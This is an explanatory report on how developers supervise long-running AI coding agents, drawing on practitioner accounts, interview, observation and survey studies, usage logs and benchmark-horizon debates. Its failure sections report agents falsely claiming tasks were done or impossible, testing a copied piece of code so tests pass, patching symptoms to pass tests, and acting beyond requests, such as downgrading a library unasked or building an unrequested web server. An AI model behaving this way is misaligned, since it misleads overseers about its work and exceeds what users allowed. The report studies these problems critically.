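Latent Space, whose writers had early access to Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote that the model stays coherent over billions of tokens and can build and repair entire systems in one go. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a model can keep pursuing a goal for days and still write code that a maintainer would reject. Ronacher also admires how relentlessly Astra works.

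### Research instead of software

Mollick also asked Fable for a map showing how far a traveller could get from various cities in a given time. Most of the difficulty was in the research rather than the software. Fable's subagents collected more than 2,200 flights, railway timetables for several countries, and road speeds from academic papers. Mollick noticed that many remote places had only estimated travel times and told Fable to find the real ones. It then looked up details such as how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island.

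In another test, Fable wrote a social science paper from a single prompt and one round of feedback. Mollick considers it the most sophisticated paper he has seen from an AI. A reader had GPT-5.5 Pro review it, and the review recommended major revision, mainly because the paper's strongest claims weren't the ones chosen in advance for testing. The reader called the paper solid but hadn't read all of it.

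Tests catch some errors in programs, but reports and papers have no equivalent. If the map gives the wrong sailing time to Pitcairn, nothing crashes to reveal the error, so someone has to compare the number with a source. A second model can suggest which claims to check, but its approval doesn't show that they are true.

### Six kinds of failure

The reported failures fall into six groups, though some episodes fit more than one.

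**Drift from the document.** In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (February 2026), a New York University researcher describes preparing an instruction file for each part of a program, including a list of things not to do. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, often didn't read the file or stopped following it after a while, so the researcher had to keep reminding them. In a smaller example, the document for the link tool in *AI Log 3* contained the right decision, but the code did something else.

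Mollick estimates that Fable made hundreds of small choices while building his map, without telling him or giving him a chance to object. He had asked for real data, and he learned that the map contained estimates only by looking at it. Filling a gap is sometimes necessary, as with lightweaver, which would have been useless without the part its developer forgot. But Fable reported that gap, so the developer knew about the decision.

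Ronacher's agents over-built and kept adding work. Their task list began with numbers such as 1, 2 and 3 and eventually reached a task called "8b2c2b2b checkpoint1". They also wrote a function for tests whose dozens of operations were identified only by number, and later let the main program depend on it.

An agent's report or its tests can make work look finished when it isn't. The NYU researcher told an agent to stop using a crude form of text matching that couldn't distinguish theorem names from variable names. The agent reported that it had removed all of it, but some remained. Mahilo's developer found that Claude sometimes copied a piece of the program into the test file and tested the copy, so the test would pass even if the real program broke.

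An agent can also wrongly report that a job is impossible. In early 2026, the developer of an online computing lab asked Claude Opus 4.5 to support Google's file storage, including encryption with keys that customers supply. A thorough set of tests already existed, so the job looked easy, but Claude gave up after half an hour. A second attempt also failed, as did one by Codex with GPT-5.1. The next day the developer asked for a version without the encryption, which Claude built quickly. Claude then added the encryption at the developer's request with only a few small changes. The specification and tests had been good from the start, but it helped to divide the job into two steps.

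The NYU researcher's agents tried many test cases but saved them only when told to, so the unsaved ones weren't available for checking later changes. Mahilo's progress file was meant to prevent this kind of loss between sessions. The developer of lightweaver asked Fable to prepare for compaction as the session approached a million tokens.

**Actions beyond the request.** The agent working on Google's storage tried to replace a software library with an older version without asking. In June, Willison watched Fable investigate a fault in a text box by writing a small web server and adding code to a page so that the browser would send measurements back. This was ingenious and apparently harmless, but he hadn't asked for it. Such actions can also be hard to follow. Ronacher found Astra writing a Python program to start a JavaScript program that started a Windows command, and he could only really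 check the result afterwards.

These failures need different remedies. Better interviews help with the gaps, and a stopping rule or spending limit would have ended Ronacher's run earlier. Drift and false completion are harder to prevent with instructions in the document, because the agent may ignore them or misreport whether it followed them. A person or another agent has to compare the result with the document.

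### How newer models fare on the same complaints

The NYU researcher mainly complained that agents looked for the smallest change that would pass the current tests. An agent would often identify the underlying cause of a bug, describe the fix as a lot of work, and patch the symptom instead. Once the researcher described a better design, the agents could implement it efficiently. Despite these problems, the researcher estimates that two weeks with agents replaced about a month of coding by hand.

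*Agentic Engineering*, written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, describes a model more willing to reconsider a design. A developer who wrote no code by hand had it build a personal assistant of about 7,300 lines, which is small enough to be a fairly easy test. Claude proposed a large reorganization of how the program handled commands. The developer put this off for about two sessions because earlier models had tended to get lost in such changes, but the reorganization went well.

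The comparison in *36 Hours with Fable* is stronger because the developer used two models on the same project. In December 2025, Opus 4.5 needed a lot of correction just to draw curved lines between boxes. Six months later, Fable built most of what was missing from the program in one go. It still needed repeated attempts at some details of the interface, such as when a box should join a group as the user drags it.

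Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, called the model slow and expensive after five and a half hours of use, but struggled to find tasks it couldn't do. In these accounts, newer models are better at keeping track of a large project and less likely to stop early. However, Ronacher, who used a much stronger model than Imhoff did, also complained of unmaintainable code. He suspects that training rewards finishing tasks and using few tokens, but barely penalizes code that people can't read. This is a guess, since he has no inside knowledge of OpenAI's training, but it would explain why models' persistence has improved faster than the tidiness of their code.

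Choices that a model makes without telling the user may become harder to notice as models improve. A weak agent that misunderstands a request often produces something obviously broken. Fable's estimated travel times appeared on a polished map, so a user might not notice that they were estimates.

### Reading takes longer than writing

In February, Ronacher wrote in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, and that people were now telling him they no longer knew what was in their own programs. Jake's Tech Solutions' *Humans as the bottleneck* (2026) describes the same change from personal experience: "I used to wait for the AI. Now the AI waits for me." *Adventures in Nodeland* also names review as the bottleneck, and its author is trying to get faster at it.

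Several of the accounts give times for both the agent and the user:

| Account | Work | Agent's time | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Useful Thing | Concord | 9.5 hours | About 1 hour of checking |
| Gales | 100-page research report | 3 hours | About 5 hours of reading |
| *A Design Engineer's Guide to Agentic Coding* | First phases of a website | Under 1 hour | 1 day listing faults, then weeks of directing repairs |
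| Pixelhop | Database migration | About 4 hours | 15 minutes during the run, plus any later review |

The small figures don't necessarily mean that the work needed little checking. Mollick chose to stop after an hour. Imhoff was also delighted with his website at first, and his estimate of the time he had saved would have been very different if he had published it that evening.

Gales reports the most extreme numbers. In 21 days his agents added 128,506 lines of code and wrote 709,673 words of documentation. He puts his own time at about 40 hours, although the hours he lists for the separate stages add up to about 52, perhaps because some overlap. By his estimate, reading all the documentation at a normal speed would have taken about 50 hours, leaving no time for anything else, so he must have approved a good deal that he hadn't read closely, if at all.

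He read one 44,000-word brief in about two hours and had perhaps three substantive comments. At the reading speed used in his 50-hour estimate, the brief would have taken more than three hours. He may have found so little wrong with it because Claude and Codex had already revised it through four rounds, but he may also have missed things by reading so quickly.

On 7 May, Gales discovered from records of real use that the product couldn't find any simulated experts for its users to interview. The model searched for everyday job titles such as "supply chain director", but the database listed official ones, and 11 requests had produced no matches. The agents diagnosed and fixed the problem in under 48 hours, with about five hours of his time. One realistic trial of the search could have exposed the fault sooner than many hours of reading.

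The developer in *Agentic Engineering* found a serious bug the same way. The assistant marked emails as read before dealing with them, so if something went wrong, the message was silently lost. The project had nearly 600 tests by the end, and Codex reviewed every saved change, but the developer says faults like this often appear only when someone uses the program every day.

Another way to save reading is to delegate it. In *AI Log 3*, the user read the supervising agent's comments on the reviewer's findings and approved its decisions instead of going through the link tool's code line by line. That saves a lot of time, but the user isn't told about faults that both agents miss. Mario Zechner, who created the Pi agent framework, is more worried about the number of mistakes. *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026) quotes his argument that a careless human programmer can add only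 so many mistakes a day, whereas a group of agents has no such limit.

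## Interviews and surveys on supervising agents

People who have left an agent running for 35 hours are more likely to write about it than people who gave one a ten-minute task. Researchers can partly correct for this bias by asking many developers the same questions or by watching them work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. None of the three studies used a random sample.

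### Short jobs and quick checks

The interview study came out in June 2026, but the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents than most of the accounts above. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

When working on production software, these developers usually gave agents only small jobs with clear limits. One said a run typically took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Longer runs were rare, though one developer reported 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes and an especially advanced user reported 15 to 20 minutes.

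Developers did most of their oversight before and after the run. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also planned with the agent and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the jobs were small, which made the results fairly easy to check afterwards. If an agent went off track, correcting it during the run often failed. One developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over, which loses far more work after six hours than after a minute.

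The developers also took four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had started learning within the past month.

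The first two shortcuts would have missed faults in projects described earlier. The agent that built the link tool departed from a correct plan, and over a million checks failed to catch Bun's 19 regressions. One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

### Seven stages of supervision

Park and colleagues started from a model that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for people supervising autopilots and industrial robots. In his model, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result.

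Each of the 19 participants had at least three years' experience in professional software development or graduate research. They brought a task from their own work that they could pursue for about 40 minutes, such as fixing faults in trading software or moving a blog to a new database. They explained their thinking as they worked, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. From the recordings and diagrams, the researchers identified seven stages:

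| Stage | What the developer does | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the standard for success, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and changes, and sometimes sends a prompt | Wait; review; or a new plan if something is badly wrong |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review |
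| Review | Reads the code, runs tests or tries the feature, and compares the result with the intention | Teach, manual fix, update assets or the next plan |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait, then review again |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Review again |
| Update assets (optional) | Adds lessons to instruction files or documentation | The next plan |

The invented job described at the start, in which the agent chose the wrong kind of database, goes through most of these stages. The developer plans for 3 hours and waits for 2, then checks on the agent and corrects it in a message. This still counts as monitoring because the agent keeps working. The developer waits 4 more hours, then reviews the result. If a feature is missing, the developer can either add it by hand or ask the agent to add it, then wait and review again. If the whole design had been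 wrong, the developer could have stopped the run and gone back to planning.

In Sheridan's account, a supervisor makes a plan and then teaches it to the machine by translating it into commands. With a coding agent, the written plan is usually the first command, so teaching is a separate step only when the agent needs correcting. Participants also wanted to distinguish waiting from monitoring. One planned the next job while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

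They also treated review as a separate stage. One participant explained that a plan can't contain everything he intends, so the agent guesses some of it, and he sees the guesses only in the result. Developers can also repeat parts of the cycle. They may revise the plan several times before starting, or check the finished work first with tests and then by using it.

The sessions were too short to show what happens when an agent works overnight. Participants could extend their diagrams to longer jobs, but only from memory. The researchers had also shown them Sheridan's model before they drew the diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose.

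### Longer runs, as described on Reddit

Park and colleagues looked beyond these sessions by analysing 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, which contained 12,912 comments. They chose the threads in which a language model had found the most passages about supervision. This selection favours long discussions among people with elaborate methods, so the threads are better for collecting ideas than for estimating how common each one is.

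Commenters had trouble keeping agents to the original intention, getting code that was good as well as working, and understanding programs they hadn't written. Many dealt with these problems by putting more effort into the plan. One claimed that a well-structured plan let agents run "for days without interruption" and produce clean code, but nobody checked the runs or the code.

One commenter advised writing a one-line definition of "done" before the agent starts, for example that a certain test passes and nothing outside a certain file changes. Another listed the files the agent could change and what it had to leave alone.

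Others used hooks, pieces of code that the harness runs automatically at set points. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent would catch a mistake before building on it. A commenter pointed out that an agent may give less weight to a written rule as its context window fills up, whereas a hook runs every time. But a hook can only enforce rules that a program can check, so it can't detect when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants.

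Like several of the earlier projects, some commenters used agents to review finished work, but they also had agents monitor work in progress. One commenter had other agents watch for an agent that was stuck and help it. This could be useful in long runs, but someone still has to decide in advance what the supervising agents should look for and when they should stop.

### How the survey got from 583 responses to 203

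Wu and colleagues ran their survey for five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited people mainly through LinkedIn posts and referrals, and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants could receive $6.

Of the 583 submissions, the researchers first removed 122 that were incomplete or duplicated, failed attention checks, or had other obvious problems. Five of these included statements that they came from bots or language models. The researchers then removed 251 that took less than 13 minutes, all from LinkedIn and referrals. Completion times from those sources fell into a fast group and a slow group, and a response that took about 13 minutes was equally likely to belong to either. After a manual check, they removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

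The researchers kept 79 of the 91 Prolific submissions but only 124 of the 492 from LinkedIn and referrals. Such heavy screening may have removed some honest people who answered quickly, and some fake answers may still have got through. The main results were in the same direction in both groups, which is reassuring.

About half of the remaining respondents used agents daily, and 64% lived in the United States. All were current users, so the survey left out people who had tried agents and given up. This probably makes agents look somewhat more helpful than they would in a survey of everyone who had tried them.

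### Why developers step in

The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65% of respondents, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Respondents also selected a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. These are shares of developers, not of interventions, so a reason many people selected might still be rare in daily work.

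Of the respondents, 65% wanted the agent to stop and check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had intervened over excessive time or spending, 63% wanted a check-in when time or spending exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of other respondents.

An agent's unattended run ends whenever it checks in with the user, so someone who wants it to work overnight has to answer its likely questions beforehand. Some users do this through long interviews with the model.

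Developers differed a lot in how much freedom they gave agents, even for the same kind of work. On a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), 53% gave a 4 or 5 for testing and 34% for planning. Wu and colleagues calculated that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between kinds of work explained about 2%.

They conclude that autonomy depends much more on the developer than on the activity. But about 70% of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from developers treating the same activities differently. If half of them trusted agents with tests but not documentation, and the other half did the reverse, the activity would affect how much autonomy every developer gave, but the differences would cancel out in the average.

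### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Checking an agent's request to run a command or install a software library is different from reviewing its finished code. A command can delete data, and an agent that reads a password file can expose the passwords, without leaving any trace in its code.

Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, and 64% often did so for at least one type. Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did, compared with 67% of the other 97, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

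The 64% is the share of developers who had at least one of the seven habits, so it doesn't mean that most approve everything. If the habits were unrelated, and each was only as common as the rarest, that share would be about 81%. The lower figure suggests that the same people tend to approve several types of action too readily, while about a third of developers don't often do so for any type.

Why would someone read code carefully but approve a command with hardly a glance? Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons, though they haven't tested any of them:

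- **Finished code is easier to judge.** The developer can see what changed and return to it later. A permission request asks them to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of other work.
- **Repetition dulls attention.** Earlier research found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.
- **Some developers may rely on interrupting instead.** In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Anthropic's usage records also show experienced users both approving more automatically and interrupting more.

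One result fits the first explanation. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Seeing the changes may help, but people who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. This adjustment matters because people who use agents more might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

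A quick approval can be sensible if the developer has seen the same harmless command many times. Developers can also list actions to approve in advance, but the survey didn't ask about these lists. Advance approval matters a great deal for an overnight run, because a single request at 2 a.m. can leave the agent idle until morning. The user has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and can check a log afterward, but only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agents' actions.

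### Less work, but tiring work

Of all respondents, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% (128 people) rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Among those 128 people, 79% reported a reduced workload, compared with about 90% of the other respondents.

These answers can both be true because one is about the total amount of work and the other is about how hard parts of it are. For example, a feature might take five hours to write by hand, two of them routine typing. If an agent writes it and the developer spends two hours checking the unfamiliar code, the developer saves three hours but has to concentrate constantly for the other two.

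The highest ratings support this explanation. Respondents most often found it very demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written (59%), to track changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and to deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Wu and colleagues compare this with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that industrial automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. She also observed that people get less practice at catching failures as failures become rarer, so more reliable agents won't necessarily be easier to supervise.

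It is harder to explain why 72% also said agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. Some may have been thinking only of writing the code, not checking it. All these figures are respondents' impressions, since nobody measured their hours or fatigue.

Agents' mistakes give developers more to check. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished tasks when they had not, 41% said agents often overcomplicated solutions, and 39% said agents often produced output that looked plausible but was wrong. Developers also had trouble with long sessions. Some 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% reported losing progress when the agent's context unexpectedly reset.

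The 41% doesn't measure how often agents falsely report that they have finished. Someone who gives an agent 50 small jobs a day might say they see this "often" even if it happens in only 5% of them, while someone who runs one long job a week might see it less often but could lose a day each time.

Of these developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents wrote. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to say this, although the link was weak.

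Only 38% of respondents said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 12% said they relied on another AI tool. Many of the users and teams described earlier had a second model or agent review the first one's work, so people who publish their methods may supervise agents quite differently from most developers.

### What would make developers give agents more freedom

Wu and colleagues asked this as an open question and sorted 175 answers into four overlapping groups. Most people (66%) wanted agents to be more reliable, for example by checking their own work or understanding the project better. To supervise agents more closely, 35% wanted to see more of what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits on what it could access or change, and 19% wanted ways to contain or undo mistakes. Overall, 59% wanted at least one of these last three things.

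One respondent would let agents work much more freely if they couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure". This is a reasonable standard for long jobs. An agent that fails one time in 20 but works on a separate copy of the project, records its actions and can't touch customers' data may be safer to leave alone than one that fails one time in 200 but makes permanent mistakes that nobody would notice.

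Among the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about giving agents more autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Part of the gap may be because the second question allowed only one answer. It is also unclear whether developers would use what they ask for. One wanted a permanent log of the agent's actions, but few respondents currently keep or check such records.

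### How common unattended work is

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a larger survey that did ask about unattended work, answered by 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. Of these, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 69% used a single agent instead of several.

In the same survey, 59% used agents at work at all. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers surveyed between May and July used coding agents at work at least weekly. A few months' growth may explain some of the gap. Stack Overflow also included students and academic researchers, while JetBrains counted only people in programming jobs and adjusted its results to match the worldwide population of developers. Because the estimates differ so much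 even on a simple question about use, the 63% is at best a rough guide to how most developers work.

None of these surveys reports how long the agents' tasks or runs lasted, so we don't know how many respondents gave agents multi-hour jobs. For example, Stack Overflow's results could count a developer as running agents on autopilot for regularly letting an agent fix a typo without asking, or for regularly leaving it to build a program overnight. The interviews and observations suggest that multi-hour jobs were a small part of what these researchers studied.

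## Records of real use: how long agents run alone and how often they succeed

Companies that sell agents can measure how long the agents run, which the surveys don't show. Their software records when each turn starts and ends, so the figures don't depend on what users remember or decide to publish.

### Most turns last about a minute

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen to about 42 minutes.

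The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that it came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious work. It suggests two reasons for the later dip: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Newer logs contain longer turns. Jellyfish Research, using data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, reports a median turn length of one minute in spring 2026. One turn in a hundred lasted more than 27 minutes, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94. The longest turns with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 150 minutes soon after its release and settled near 90 by late April. These figures don't show that the longest turns have doubled since January, because Anthropic's data covers everyone who used Claude Code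 interactively, while Jellyfish's covers only its customers' employees.

A long turn can involve little work. In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. The longest turns also had fewer commits per minute than ordinary ones. They contained about 20 times as many commits, which is why Jellyfish calls long-running agents more productive, but they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn.

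Jellyfish also reports that people were little involved in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this gap follows from the length of the turns, since two minutes of typing make up two thirds of the total time if the agent works for one minute, but about 2% if it works for 94.

### What the turn times leave out

Turn times make long jobs look rarer than they are. If an agent stopped to ask 30 questions during a 6-hour run, the log would show about 30 turns of 12 minutes each. Long turns also make up a larger share of agents' working time than of all turns, since one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones. Anthropic's figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude agents started by scheduled scripts, which probably account for some of the longest unattended runs.

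METR's 50% horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, while the 42-minute turns in Anthropic's study are timed by how long the agent ran. At the time of the study, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours, about seven times as long as those turns. An agent that works about seven times as fast as a person could therefore finish a five-hour task in one turn.

Anthropic accepts that the two can't be compared directly, but still concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be true, but short turns are weak evidence for it, because someone who wants a single function renamed has no use for a longer turn. Anthropic's records of its own employees' use are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude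 itself rated how hard each task was and whether it succeeded.

### Who stops the agent

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of being interrupted, nearly a third of four-turn sessions would include an interruption.

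According to Anthropic, newcomers check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction from any user. The figures compare people at different stages and don't follow the same people over time, so some of the difference may arise because people who keep using the product differ from those who stop.

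Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and next most often to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Users interrupted for more varied reasons. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, they already had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean the agent was failing, so a success rate that counts only unaided work could understate how well the agent did.

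### Success in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at how about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions ended. About 235,000 people ran these sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it.

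The researchers couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, so they had Claude read each transcript and judge whether the user had achieved their goal. They also applied a stricter standard, "verified success", which additionally required at least one piece of concrete evidence in the record, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the request, or the user confirming that the work was right.

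Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, which is different from knowing how to program. For example, an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28 to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91 to 92% |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | up to 15% |
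| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80 to 81% |
| Gave up with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5 to 7% |

These rates come from comparing sessions that match on kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and the user's broad type of occupation. Most of the benefit comes from knowing a moderate amount, and being an expert adds little more. Users in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else.

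The link between users' knowledge and success is plausible, but part of it may come from how the two were measured. Claude rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make the user look less knowledgeable. People who know the subject may also be more likely to run tests or confirm a result, so their successes would more often count as verified.

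The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success. In the table, the same sessions by users with at least intermediate knowledge succeed about 30% of the time by the stricter standard and over 90% by the looser one. Many of the sessions that meet only the looser standard may have been complete successes that left no hard evidence.

### OpenAI's success rates by task length

Anthropic didn't sort these sessions by how long the work would have taken a person, but OpenAI did this for its own research organisation. That organisation includes managers and people who build infrastructure as well as researchers.

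OpenAI published its first analysis in September 2026, covering January to July. It used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The remaining tasks probably had results that were easy to check, and agents tend to do better on those. The task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, whereas METR times people on the same tasks it gives to agents.

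In November, OpenAI updated the analysis with rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human-equivalent time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better when people helped. In the September analysis, over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, the total success rate was more than double the 13% of tasks that agents completed alone, or over 26%. If it was still true in October, the total was over 70%. These totals are only illustrations, because OpenAI changed its method between the two posts and agents may have needed less help by October.

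Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, also reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. The lowest rate was 25%, for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

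The overall success rate can therefore rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring jobs and jobs writing code to run models, the agents would succeed at 52% of them at the rates above. With three monitoring jobs for every coding job, they would succeed at about 66%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its rates. Its September post reported notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rates.

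Monitoring also complicates estimates of task length. A person who watches a training run for six hours may be active for only a few minutes, so this counts as a six-hour task only if the estimate includes the waiting time.

OpenAI's judge can also miss faults that appear later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some seemingly finished work contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. The judge could count such a task as a failure if the researcher found the mistake in the same session, but not if the mistake was discovered weeks later, as some of Bun's regressions were.

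OpenAI has an interest in showing that its agents are useful, and nobody outside the company has checked the ratings. But it also published a 25% success rate for writing an important kind of code, which suggests that the figures are not just advertising. They are the best public evidence on how well agents do real jobs that take several hours, at least for people who build such agents for a living.

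According to the Russian report, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, up from about 4. This is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. These figures don't show how long any single agent worked without a person stepping in.

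### Naam's argument against the benchmark horizons

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these records to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is about 16 minutes, even after raising the company's figures to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

He also uses data that Google DeepMind published when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart is similar to OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. It gives an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

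The benchmark figures are far higher. METR's tests gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. For newer models, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. These are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times their figures from real use. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, is more than 100 times too high.

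Naam adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the scenario would predict. He concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks while real work is messy, and that forecasters should start from records of real work now that some exist.

### How much of the gap is real

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, gives rough horizons for unaided work. The calculation below places the 2-to-4-hour tasks at 2.8 hours and the 4-to-8-hour tasks at 5.7, the middle of each range on a scale of doublings:

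| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are well outside the range of the data, so they are very uncertain, although October's happens to match Naam's figure. They hardly change in seven months. The 50% horizon doubles every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update. So Naam seems right that the gap is growing, but at 50% success it is growing slowly.

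His multiples also make the difference sound larger than someone handing over a job would find it. If the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve predicts they would succeed at about 76 to 83% of tasks in the middle of the 4-to-8-hour range, depending on which of the slopes calculated earlier it uses. OpenAI's agents succeeded alone at 35% of tasks in that range. That is a large shortfall, but agents that succeed at about a third of such tasks can do jobs much longer than 16 minutes.

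Part of the shortfall may come from METR's use of newcomers' times, since an expert who knows the code might need as little as a tenth as long. Naam mentions this and replies that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. That is true, but a factor of ten would account for most of a factor of 33 and leave only about 3.3 to explain. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, METR would count their tasks as longer, and its curve would predict less success:

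| How much longer a newcomer would need | Predicted success on OpenAI's 4-to-8-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| No longer | 76 to 83% |
| 3 times as long | 62 to 67% |
| 10 times as long | 43 to 45% |

Even the last row is above OpenAI's 35%, and ten times is the top of the range, so something else must also be making real work harder.

One possible explanation is the choice of tasks. OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they need done, and unlike METR, they may have only a rough idea of the goal when they start. As agents improve, researchers may also try harder tasks of the same length, which would hold success rates down. But researchers can also avoid giving agents tasks they expect them to fail, which METR's test doesn't allow.

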